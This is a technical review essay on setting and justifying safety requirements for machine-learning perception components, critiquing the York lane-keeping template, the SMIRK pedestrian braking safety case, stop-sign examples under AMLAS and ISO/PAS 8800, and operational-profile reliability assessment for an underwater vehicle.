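Engineers often write requirements with a sentence template to avoid missing conditions and vague wording. Shahbeigi and colleagues first try a common one, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS). Under this template, the detector must pass the lane positions to the tracker whenever the markings are visible.

This requirement is usable for ordinary software, but an ML model will sometimes output wrong positions or none at all, and its first mistake would break the requirement. The requirement also sets no limits on the size, frequency or duration of errors, and does not specify the weather in which it applies. The York template has a field for each of these. The example below combines the case study's figures with an invented context and confidence level.

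| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Context: the part of the ODD where the requirement applies | On a straight highway in dry daylight, |
| Condition | when lane markings are visible, |
| Metric | the error in the car's sideways position |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | shall not exceed 0.66 metres |
| Number of inputs | for more than 143 consecutive images, |
| Probability of failure | except with a probability below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, |
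| Confidence | shown with 95% confidence. |

The field for the number of inputs is the most useful addition. One bad image out of 100 per second does no harm, and the field lets engineers state that in the requirement.

The confidence field is the least finished. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe it both as how often the condition must hold, such as "always" or at least 90% of the time, and as the uncertainty about the requirement. This confuses how often the car stays within a limit with how strong the test evidence is. They leave the field for a later paper, and the four model requirements contain no confidence level. Without one, a team cannot calculate how many test images it needs. Pai's figure of 26,393 samples followed directly from his choice of confidence.

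The template extends that of FRET, a NASA tool for writing requirements, which Shahbeigi and colleagues say was designed for deterministic components. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) has since added an optional probability field to FRET, for phrases such as "with probability > 0.99", and *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes this field as part of the language. FRET also translates each sentence into a logical formula that other software can analyse. The York template's main remaining addition is the confidence field.

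### How an accuracy of 0.973 comes out

To calculate the accuracy threshold, Shahbeigi and colleagues have to account for the tendency of errors to occur together in successive images, a problem that Pai's binomial formula left open. They assume that the model's error rate starts at P and grows by a factor of 1.05 with each image. They require the cumulative probability of failure over 143 images to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. This gives P < 0.027, so the accuracy must be at least 0.973.

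They do not print the formula, and the most obvious reading gives a different answer. If P simply grew by 5% per image, it would be about 1,070 times larger after 143 steps, and the limit on P would be 6 × 10⁻¹³. The published figure does come out if one multiplies the error probabilities of all 143 images:

P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × … × 1.05¹⁴²P = P¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ ≤ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is a sensible way to calculate the chance of 143 errors in a row if each factor is the chance of another error after all the previous ones. But with P = 0.027, the factors exceed one from the 76th image onward and reach about 28, and a probability cannot exceed one. These values make a long run of errors seem far more likely than the model implies, so the formula sets the acceptable error rate too low. Capping the factors at one raises the highest acceptable P to 0.243 and lowers the required accuracy to 0.757.

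The same limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives very different thresholds under other assumptions:

| Assumption about successive errors | Highest error rate per image | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 86% | 0.14 |
| 5% growth, stopping at one | 24% | 0.76 |
| 10% growth, stopping at one | 14% | 0.86 |
| 5% growth without a stop, as published | 2.7% | 0.973 |
| One error means that all 143 images are wrong | 0.00000006% | 0.9999999994 |

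The accuracy threshold therefore depends almost entirely on how errors persist. Shahbeigi and colleagues call their growth model conservative but give no source for the factor of 1.05. A team could measure this factor by running the machine learning component on recorded drives and counting how often an error follows one error, ten errors or fifty. However, the long runs of errors that matter will be rare in the recordings.

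The units are a smaller problem. The perception requirement limits failures per hour, whereas the 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to each run of 143 images. An hour contains about 2,500 such runs, so the probability of a failure in an hour could reach 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, about 320 times the perception limit. Correcting this in the published formula only lowers the acceptable error rate from 2.7% to 2.6%, because the formula raises P to the power of 143 and a small change in P therefore has a large effect on the result.

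### The step from 0.973 to 0.889

Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate 0.973 but select 0.889 as a practical lower bound, after balancing the calculated value against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results". This allows the model to be wrong in 11.1% of cases, about four times as many as the calculated value allows. They give no calculation for 0.889 and report no validation results.

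A lower threshold could well be justified, because the tracker bridges short gaps and many errors hardly move the car. If the tracker places the lane centre halfway between the two detected lines, one line has to be wrong by 1.32 metres to shift the centre by 0.66 metres. The accuracy calculation counts every misclassification as a failure, including those that shift the centre by only a few centimetres. An accuracy of 0.889 would also be well above the 0.757 required under the corrected growth model.

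But without numbers, these arguments can't justify choosing 0.889 over 0.95 or 0.80. The perception requirements allow 143 bad images and 0.94 seconds of extrapolation, so they may already account for the tracker's ability to bridge gaps. If so, using that ability to lower the accuracy threshold would count the same protection twice.

Validation results are an even weaker reason to lower a threshold. Suppose a team needs 0.973, trains its best model and measures 0.90. If it then sets the threshold at 0.889, the model passes because the team fitted the requirement to it. Test results can legitimately change a threshold when they measure something other than the model's own performance, such as how many errors the tracker absorbs. The case study does not report which kind of result it used.

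Neither threshold applies to systematic failures, which a particular kind of input triggers every time. Shahbeigi and colleagues rightly say that developers must remove these failures, however improbable they are. They add that any reproducible failure found in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions, so the team must repeat the safety process. Taken literally, this rule would reject every model with an accuracy below 100%, because all of a trained network's mistakes are reproducible. The rule makes sense for failures across a type of scene, such as concrete roads in low sun, but then someone has to judge when several mistakes are enough to count as that kind of failure.

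### Recall and precision still rest on 2.7%

Shahbeigi and colleagues derive the recall and precision limits by requiring that at most 2.7% of cases are errors and at most 79.8% of images contain no detection. Just before this, they had relaxed the 2.7% limit to 11.1%.

The 79.8% limit is the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. It comes from the requirement that fewer than 94 images in a row may lack a detection. The derivation assumes that the images are independent, although the accuracy calculation assumed that errors persist. The limit also covers images in which the model correctly detects nothing because no marking is visible. How often that happens depends on the road, so a model could exceed the limit without making a mistake.

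They say they explored the combinations of errors that satisfy both constraints, but do not show how. The constraints alone do not produce the published limits of 0.910 and 0.995. If 20.2% of cases contain a detection and all the errors are misses, recall is 0.202/0.229, or 0.882. If all the errors are false detections, precision is 0.175/0.202, or 0.866. The published limits are stricter, so they must depend on something else.

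The recall and precision requirements are still too lenient to keep errors within 2.7%. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test cases contain a marking. A model detects 820 of them, misses 80 and reports four markings that do not exist. Its recall is 0.911 and its precision 0.995, so it meets both requirements, but it makes 84 errors, a rate of 8.4%. With markings in 90% of cases, recall would have to be at least 0.97 to keep errors within 2.7%.

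This model's accuracy is 0.916, which also passes. Any model that meets the recall and precision limits has an accuracy of at least 0.906, whatever the mix of cases, so lowering the accuracy threshold from 0.973 to 0.889 made the accuracy requirement redundant.

Shahbeigi and colleagues consider it more dangerous to report a marking closer to the car than the real one, or where none exists, than to report one further away, but all three errors lower precision equally. They also set a length of 30 centimetres for false detections, to exclude debris and scraps of worn paint. They base this length on the shortest standard broken marking and expect to adjust it after tests. They explain this choice more clearly than they explain 0.889.

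The location requirement has a unit error. It limits the mean squared error of correct detections to 0.66 metres, but the square of a distance is in square metres. A limit of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, more than the perception requirement allows. To match 0.66 metres, the limit would have to be 0.66², or 0.44 square metres.

Even the corrected limit would not enforce the perception requirement if the team averages the squared error over a whole test set. Suppose the model places both lines 1.1 metres too far to the left in 200 consecutive images and perfectly in another 800. The mean squared error is 0.24 square metres, so the model passes. On the road, the 1.1-metre error would last two seconds, enough to take the car over the line.

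### Partial domains make robustness testable

All these thresholds apply to one set of conditions, such as a sunny day. To extend them, Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the ODD into partial operational domains. Each is a branching list of conditions, such as road layout, weather and other traffic, and differs from every other in at least one condition. The team starts with a base domain, changes one condition, such as sun to rain, and adds the result as a new domain. It continues until the domains together cover everything in the ODD that affects the model. The team keeps a record of conditions that do not affect the model, such as air temperature, and labels them as excluded.

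Each domain then gets its own performance requirements, such as "recall in the rain domain shall be greater than 0.910", which can be tested, unlike "the lane detector shall be robust to rain". Robustness here means meeting the performance requirements in every domain, whereas AMLAS suggests developing performance and robustness requirements separately. The track detector in safe.trAIn similarly had to reach a minimum score in each condition. The York method adds a way to check which combinations are missing.

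Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) show in *CUBICS* why the division is worthwhile. They tested an object detector on road images from the BDD100K data set and estimated its recall for people at 0.653 overall and 0.650 on clear days. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22 people. The test included 24,650 people in total, so those 22 had almost no effect on the overall score.

Herd and colleagues' method could also fill the template's empty confidence field. It adds two imaginary observations, normally one success and one failure, to the real ones. For fog at dawn or dusk, this gives an estimated recall of 6/24, or 0.25, with an uncertainty of 2/24, or 0.083. On clear days, with 4,242 people, the uncertainty is 0.0005. There was only one case of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The plain recall is therefore zero, but the method estimates it at 0.33 with an uncertainty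 of 0.67, a clear sign that the team needs more data.

The number of domains grows quickly. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, apply the idea to camera faults such as scratches, ageing and a distorting windscreen. They sort the faults into five groups and list the combinations within each, which gives grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations. Experts can rule out combinations that make no sense, but this shrinks only one grid, from 144 to 108. The position paper uses assumed expert input for illustration and sets no thresholds.

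The five grids contain 252 situations. To show a precision above 0.995 with 95% confidence in one situation, a team needs 598 independent detections, none of them false. Covering all 252 would take about 150,000. If faults from different groups can occur together, there are about 81 million combinations. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues leave the choice of which domains to test first to future work. That choice is another judgement, and it determines what the tests can find.

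Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object to describing the domain in human terms. A network processes arrays of numbers, so it may fail on things other than the fog and rain that people find difficult. Their example is a detector that mistook street art on a building for a bus. A lane detector might pass in every kind of weather and still follow a shiny strip of tar, for which nobody would have defined a domain. Ryan and McDermid warn that more detailed human descriptions can create false confidence, and propose probing the model to find where it fails.

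The objection is correct about what the domains can miss, but less convincing as a reason to spend less effort on them. The fog result came from an ordinary human category, and Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible their alternative is. A team can use both approaches, adding a domain whenever probing reveals a new weakness. This fits the York method, which requires the team to update the domains when it discovers a relevant condition.

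### Traceable does not mean justified

Shahbeigi and colleagues left the full derivations, the general method, the comparison with FRET, the confidence field and the specification of the partial domains for later publications. As of July 2026, the University of York's *Research papers*, a list of publications by the authors' research centre, did not include a longer version of the case study. The step from 0.973 to 0.889 and the derivation of the recall and precision limits remain unexplained.

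In their earlier survey, Shahbeigi and Hawkins criticised another method because it linked requirements without giving the rationale. They recommended satisfaction arguments, which explain why meeting the lower requirements is enough to meet the higher one. The case study follows this advice in form, with a table that links every requirement to a justification, but the justification for 0.889 is only half a sentence long.

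The table is still valuable because its explicit chain lets a reader find where the calculation stops and a person chooses a number, and check that the later limits still use the old number. An assessor who saw only the three final thresholds, each a precise decimal, might assume that all of them came from the vehicle's limit of 10⁻⁸. But a link in the chain records only that someone connected two requirements. Judging whether 0.889 is low enough to be achievable and high enough to be safe requires evidence about the car.

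Some of that evidence could come from testing the model together with the steering. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato, 2022) points out that accuracy and the F1 score, which combines recall and precision, became standard for lane detection after a 2017 competition without adequate research into whether they reflect driving performance. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found no justification for the competition's thresholds of 20 pixels and 0.85. Sato proposes measuring how far the car deviates sideways when it steers by the model's output.

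This measurement is in metres, so a team can compare it directly with the 0.66-metre limit. The team could lower a model's accuracy step by step, from 0.973 to 0.889 and below, and record when the car starts to stray for more than 143 images. The result would depend on which errors the team chose, since scattered misses and a two-second run of misses can give the same accuracy. But it would show how much error the tracker absorbs, which is the missing justification for the 0.889 figure.

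## Pedestrian emergency braking: a published safety case with thresholds and test results

The lane-keeping study gives thresholds but no test results. Both are available for SMIRK, a Swedish demonstrator that brakes automatically for pedestrians, because its developers published the software, the image data and the safety case for its ML component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how they built the safety case with AMLAS, the University of York's process for assuring ML components.

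### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. **Scoping.** The team decides which of the system's safety requirements the ML component has to fulfil. If other equipment or a person can catch its errors, the component may have less to fulfil.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team translates these into requirements on the model's performance and its robustness.
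3. **Data.** The team specifies what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Model learning.** The developers train candidate models, test them on the internal test data and record the reasons for their choices.
5. **Verification.** The team tests the chosen model on the verification data, which the developers have not used.
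6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model in the system and tests the two together.

AMLAS starts from a level of acceptable risk that someone else has already set. Hawkins and colleagues list three sources for it: the performance of an existing system, existing standards, and the views of stakeholders such as experts and users. Those views may draw on vehicle dynamics, law and ethics, personal experience or the failures of similar systems, so they can include both calculations and intuition.

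The numbers for the model appear in the second stage. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure, noting that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30. They point out that society lets human drivers and doctors interpret vague standards of acceptable risk for themselves. When a model takes over the task, domain experts and ML developers must agree on a number at the design stage.

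The team then has to check that the requirements are good enough, usually by having experts review them or by simulating a system that meets them. Simulation is the better check on a threshold, because it can show whether a system that only just meets it is safe.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. Its operational design domain (ODD) is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line.

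SMIRK uses radar to track objects ahead. When one is less than four seconds from a collision, the neural network YOLOv5 checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the "safety cage", checks whether the object resembles the training images. This network was trained to compress and reconstruct those images, so it reconstructs unfamiliar objects badly. If the object passes this check and a few common-sense rules, such as that a pedestrian cannot be in mid-air, SMIRK brakes with full force. If the cage rejects the object, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver and ignores that object from then on.

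The hazard analysis found two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something harmless, which could cause a fatal accident that the driver has almost no chance of preventing.

### Where the numbers come from

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) had already set out requirements for a self-driving car approaching a crossing. Borg and colleagues adapted many of them and took the remaining numbers from elsewhere.

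| SMIRK requirement | Threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision at which the camera check starts | 4 seconds | An earlier pedestrian detection system, PeVi; checked against braking distances |
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | An example in AMLAS; checked against SMIRK's own performance |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | "Inspired by" a 2019 paper by Henriksson and others |
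| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | The same 2019 paper |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss | At most 1% | One miss in five from Gauerhof and colleagues; no source for the 1% |
| Position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm | Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images per second | More speed would hardly shorten the braking distance |

Only the four seconds and the processing speed are clearly linked to braking physics. At 70 km/h the car travels 78 metres in four seconds, which probably explains the 80-metre limit too. Stopping at 8 metres per second squared takes 24 metres, so SMIRK has 2.8 seconds, or 28 images, to recognise the pedestrian before the car must start braking.

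The crossing study also bases its detection distance on braking. The car must identify pedestrians from 50 metres away, because Gauerhof and colleagues estimate that it needs about that distance to stop comfortably from 60 km/h if it loses 20 km/h every second. At that rate, the car would stop in three seconds at an average of 30 km/h, which takes only 25 metres. Fifty metres is how far it would travel in three seconds without braking. The error makes the requirement safer, because it gives the car an extra 1.5 seconds to react.

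They allow one miss in five images because the computer may be too slow to find every object in every image, and because the next component in their car ignores changes that last for only one image. They chose 50 centimetres because they judged it a sufficient safety margin.

Borg and colleagues kept the number from the one-in-five rule for SMIRK, although its original justification no longer applied. The crossing study's camera takes 30 images per second, so five images span 0.17 seconds. SMIRK processes ten per second, so five images span half a second, in which the car travels almost 10 metres at top speed. SMIRK also has no component that ignores single images, so one image that passes every check makes it brake.

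Hawkins and colleagues give no justification for the 93%, which they use in an example of a performance requirement. The figure does not appear in the crossing study, which contains another of their example requirements word for word.

SMIRK's robustness requirements have no thresholds of their own. The component must identify pedestrians throughout the ODD, whatever their upright pose, size or appearance. People who sit or lie on the road are outside its scope.

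### What the tests found

For the final test, engineers from the company Infotiv, who had not helped develop the model, used 208,884 simulated images. These showed a woman in business clothes, a child, a male road worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which were in the training data.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
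| Missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences with more than one miss | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds, about half the time allowed.

The detector alone raised too many false alarms, partly because it classified pyramids as people. The safety cage solved this problem but made SMIRK miss about 18 times as many pedestrians within 50 metres.

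Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but this is true only with a looser limit on sequences than the written one. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, whereas the test allowed it in up to 3%, and SMIRK with its cage reached 2.3%. Without the cage, SMIRK meets the 1% limit but fails on false alarms, so neither version meets all the requirements as written. They don't explain the change from 1% to 3%, which may be a slip or may have been made after somebody saw a result.

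The 93% also depends on how many images contain a pedestrian. The testers divided the number of pedestrians identified by the number of images within 80 metres, including 5,880 that show no pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. If a tenth of the images had contained no pedestrian, a perfect detector would have scored 90% and failed. Counted over pedestrians alone, recall was 99.9% without the cage and 98.0% with it.

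The false alarm limit has the opposite weakness. It allows 158 false alarms in the 158,066 images within 80 metres. If all of these were in the 5,880 images without a pedestrian, the detector would be wrong in 2.7% of those. An object can appear in 40 images during the four seconds before a collision, and SMIRK brakes after a detection in just one, so it could brake for many harmless objects and still meet the limit. Some of the false alarms are harmless, though. The testers counted a detection as false if its box overlapped the true one by less than half (an IoU below 0.5), so a distant child in a badly fitting box counted as a false alarm, even though braking for that child would be right, as Borg and colleagues point out.

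### The road worker

Infotiv also tested the model on separate slices of the data. These are the recall figures at all distances:

| Slice | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Man (the road worker) | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Child | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| Running | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Walking | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| At the edge of the image | 84.0% | 78.1% |

The figure for people at the edge of the image may be less alarming than it looks. It covers only 1,031 images of people entering or leaving the camera's view, and many of the misses may delay detection only slightly.

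Borg and colleagues regard children as the most troublesome slice and show that SMIRK meets its main thresholds for them. Nearly all the children it missed were more than 80 metres away. Within 80 metres, SMIRK with its safety cage detected 99.4% of children.

The published counts suggest that the road worker is a bigger problem. The cage rejected 2,546 images of him that the detector had recognised, compared with 203 of the child and 13 of the woman, all within 50 metres. The three people appeared in the same scenarios, so each accounts for about 29,000 images at that range. SMIRK missed the worker in about 2,600 of his images, or 9%, which is above the 7% limit even though the overall miss rate was 3.2%.

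The cage worked as intended, because the adults in the training images wore casual or business clothes and a man in work clothes differed from them. But a road worker is one of the people a car is most likely to meet on a country road. If the cage rejects the first image of him, SMIRK will not brake for him at all. This can happen at speeds up to about 45 km/h, at which the four-second check begins within 50 metres. The requirement on appearance has no threshold, so this result did not count as a failure.

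Tests of the complete system did not reveal the problem either. Borg and colleagues ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, including four with the road worker. But even if the scenarios were a random sample, 25 successes would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake less than about 11% of the time.

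The car still hit the pedestrian in two of these scenarios. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit them at 15.99 m/s. Full braking over that distance should have slowed the car far more, and the paper does not explain why it didn't. Both scenarios counted as passed because the test only required SMIRK to start braking.

### Thresholds fitted to what the detector can do

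Borg and colleagues say they "empirically validated" the 93% threshold, first in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. This shows that their detector can reach 93%, but not that a car with such a detector is safe. If the detector had reached only 88%, the same reasoning would have supported a threshold of 88%, so this reasoning could never show that the detector isn't good enough.

Developers can adjust a detector to meet a threshold without changing the threshold itself. SMIRK's developers set the minimum confidence for reporting a pedestrian at 0.448 to keep false alarms below 0.1% on the development data. When the detector encountered unfamiliar shapes, the false alarm rate rose to 0.42% in the internal test and 0.21% in the final test. The developers kept the 0.1% limit, so the detector failed, which showed that SMIRK needed the safety cage.

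A threshold can also be too loose to be useful. The detector alone missed 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 metres, so its miss rate could rise almost 40-fold before it exceeded the 7% limit. If retraining made the detector worse, testing against this requirement would probably not reveal it.

Borg and colleagues took several steps to avoid misleading themselves. Independent engineers tested the model on data that the developers had not used. Reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the requirements, first individually and then as a group, and added requirements on size and appearance. The developers also published everything so that others could check it.

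The independent test is a check on the measured results, but not on the threshold. The reviewers could have challenged the 93%, but the paper doesn't report that they did. Publication is the most useful safeguard, because nobody outside the project could have worked out the miss rate for the road worker without the full counts.

The team could also have used its simulator to test the thresholds, as AMLAS suggests. It could have made an artificial detector miss 1%, 7% and 20% of images, both at random and in long runs of consecutive images, and recorded when the car began to hit people. A threshold from that experiment would not depend on how good the real detector was.

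Gauerhof and colleagues wrote their requirements before they knew how their model performed. They trained a network on JAAD, a public collection of driving videos. Its miss rate, averaged over a range of false alarm rates, was 29% for pedestrians taller than 50 pixels and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe, so some British types of crossing were missing, and most pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. The researchers could not test the one-in-five rule. They concluded that the data were inadequate and listed what to add. If they had fitted the threshold to the result instead, they could have set a limit of 30% and passed.

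### A very large argument for an empty road

Zeller and Schnitzer object that even this "very restricted" domain led to a huge safety argument, and that it is unclear whether the argument is complete and detailed enough. The case covers one pedestrian on an empty road in good weather, and it consists of 34 documents, data sets and other items, including about 185 gigabytes of image data. Borg and colleagues agree that the case is large but maintain that it is complete, and they invite others to check.

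The test results support the objection. The formal inspections, the independent testers and the authors all missed the two different limits on sequences and the poor result for the road worker. In an argument of this size, reviewers can easily check that every document exists and still overlook a number that contradicts another. A shorter case would not necessarily be safer, though, since it might have left out the counts that reveal the problem. The list of AI safety concerns that Zeller and Schnitzer use for trains does not guarantee completeness either.

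Few companies are likely to publish their own safety cases for comparison. Borg and colleagues found that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, even for a system that exists only in a simulator.

### One stop sign, two explanations

Two publications from 2025 use the same example, a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents the journal version of AMLAS. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, applies that automotive standard, which leaves the choice of thresholds to each project.

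Both start with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. From this and the number of signs on the road, the team works out how often the car may miss any one sign. The camera's frame rate and the decision software then determine how many images have to show a detection, and the car's speed and brakes determine from how far away. The result is three requirements for the component:

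- It detects a stop sign in 95% of images within 80 metres.
- It reports a sign that is not there in fewer than 1% of images.
- It places the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Paterson and colleagues suggest basing the permitted number of misses on a comparison with a careful and competent human driver, while Hawkins refers to an analysis under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. Neither publication gives the number, so nobody can check the 95% figure. The requirements are identical despite these different sources, so the figures are probably illustrative rather than calculated.

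Both then replace the three requirements with a single requirement for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the detector's confidence threshold varies. Its value also depends on how closely the boxes must fit. A single figure is convenient, but a model can reach it without meeting all three original requirements. For example, a model that finds the sign in 90% of images, with well-fitting boxes and no false alarms, has an average precision of 0.90. It passes, but misses twice as many images as the first requirement allows.

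Paterson and colleagues and Hawkins both say that the team has to justify the 0.90 threshold, but the check they propose on the position error would show only that the threshold is not needlessly strict. The check is meant to show that a box that fits too badly to meet the threshold also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. To show that the threshold is safe, the team has to prove the converse, that any model that breaks the 1.2-metre limit also falls below 0.90.

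For robustness, the model must keep its 0.90 across ranges of rain, fog, glare and sign damage that domain experts help to set. In the BSI example, the chosen model does so up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. The aim is to be at least as good in fog as a competent driver, but neither publication gives drivers' performance or the visibility in metres that corresponds to 0.5. Without those figures, the test cannot show whether the model matches a driver.

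Both publications keep the threshold separate from the model's performance. The developers train many models, discard those that fail the requirements, and choose the remaining model with the best compromise between missed pedestrians and false alarms. Hawkins suggests that if the chosen model then fails in thick fog, the team could renegotiate the system's requirements so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog. This is safer than lowering the threshold because the car no longer operates in conditions it cannot handle, but it works only if the car can reliably detect when the fog is too thick.

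## An underwater vehicle: turning robustness tests into a failure probability

A test can show that a stop-sign detector copes with a haze level of 0.5, but not how often the car will run a stop sign, because that depends partly on how often the car drives through thick haze. Researchers at the University of Liverpool, Heriot-Watt University and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory have built a method that accounts for this. They measure robustness in many small groups of similar inputs, weight each result by how often the group occurs in use, and add the weighted results to get a failure probability.

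In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues published the calculation for classifiers, networks that assign each input to a class. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues fitted it into a safety argument for a whole system and tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle. The journal version followed in 2023.

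### From guide words to a target for the network

The safety argument starts with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the connections between a system's parts and asks what happens if the flow along each one deviates from the plan. Guide words such as "no", "late" and "wrong" prompt the questions. For example, a vehicle that inspects a pier might use a network to tell its steering software which objects are obstacles. The team would ask what happens if the network reports nothing, reports a pier leg too late for the vehicle to turn, or classifies the leg as seaweed. The team then notes the causes, consequences and safeguards, links the deviations into scenarios that end in an accident, and draws a fault tree from the scenarios.

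The team can use the numbers in the tree to calculate a target for the network. In this invented example, the vehicle must not hit the pier in more than one mission in 1,000, and the sonar fails to prevent the collision in 2% of cases. The network can therefore make a dangerous error in at most 0.001 / 0.02 = 5% of missions. If each mission contains ten critical images and misclassifying one is enough to cause a dangerous error, the network can misclassify at most about 0.5% of them. As with the aircraft sign detector, the division assumes that the network and the sonar fail independently, but a cloud of bubbles could disturb both the camera and the sonar.

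The usual HAZOP guide words may not be enough for ML. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies a modified HAZOP to underwater vehicles. It analyses three levels of the system separately, then relates them to each other, and adds new guide words, causes and safeguards related to ML.

Dong and colleagues set no numerical target for their vehicle. In slides on the project, Zhao explains that such vehicles are used in ways too new to have accident statistics, and asks whether human divers doing similar work could serve as a comparison. Someone would first have to measure how often divers fail, the same difficulty the safe.trAIn partners faced with train drivers. Without a target, the fault tree shows how the network can contribute to an accident but not how good the network has to be.

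### Four steps from robustness to a probability

Zhao and colleagues estimate the probability of misclassification per input (pmi), which is the chance that the network gets the next input in operation wrong. Robustness alone cannot provide this, because it usually means only that a small change to the input leaves the answer unchanged. As they point out, a network that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly robust and completely unreliable. They therefore count how often the answer stays correct, in four steps:

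1. Divide the set of all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct answer.
2. Estimate Opᵢ, the probability that the next input falls into cell i. Together these probabilities form the operational profile, a description of how people will use the system.
3. Establish the correct answer for each cell, generate random inputs inside it, and measure λᵢ, the share that the network gets wrong.
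4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the products:

pmi = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

The third step requires fewer labelled images than an ordinary test, which needs one for every trial. One labelled image can be used for thousands of trials here, because the variants generated from it all share its label.

The example below has three cells, which are far larger than real ones.

| Cell | Chance of meeting it (Op) | Share of wrong answers (λ) | Contribution to pmi |
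|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 0.900 | 0.002 | 0.00180 |
| Murky water | 0.099 | 0.020 | 0.00198 |
| Cloud of sand | 0.001 | 0.600 | 0.00060 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.00438 |

The network performs very badly in a cloud of sand, but the vehicle seldom meets one, so this cell contributes least to the total. The total is below the 0.005 from the fault tree. An unweighted average of the three error rates would be 0.21, about 50 times the total.

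Developers can also use the weights to decide where to work. Halving the errors in murky water lowers the pmi by 0.00099, more than eliminating all errors in sand would. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) likewise warn that teams may spend their testing budget on failures that are unrealistic or hardly ever occur in operation.

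But the network in this example could be wrong about every image of a sand cloud and still meet the target, with a pmi of 0.00478. This is acceptable if the clouds occur in open water, but if the vehicle's own propellers stir them up next to the pier, most of the dangerous errors happen in the cell with the smallest weight. The formula weights errors by frequency, and the fault tree covers severity, so the team has to apply the formula only to the critical images or calculate a separate pmi for each kind of dangerous error.

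Frequency is also a poor guide when an attacker chooses the inputs, because an attacker who finds one bad cell can use it every time, however small its weight. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, links worst-case robustness to security and average robustness to safety.

### A test case with 62,500 cells

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the calculation on a challenge from Siemens Mobility. The task is to train a network to classify points in a square and then give an upper bound on the probability that it misclassifies the next random point. If the points stand for traffic lights, mistaking red for green is dangerous, while the opposite error only affects performance.

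To set the cell size, they measured how close together points of different classes came, which gave a limit of 0.004013. They then chose cells with sides of 0.004, which divides the unit square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They justified this approach with earlier research on real image collections, where the distance between pictures of different classes was typically three to seven times the size of the small changes that robustness tests normally make.

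The limit's accuracy depends on the sample. A further data point can reduce the smallest distance between classes but never increase it, so the estimate tends to be too large. If a cell contains points with different labels, Zhao and colleagues cautiously set its error rate to 100%. But if the boundary between two classes runs through a cell and all the known points lie on one side, the problem goes undetected.

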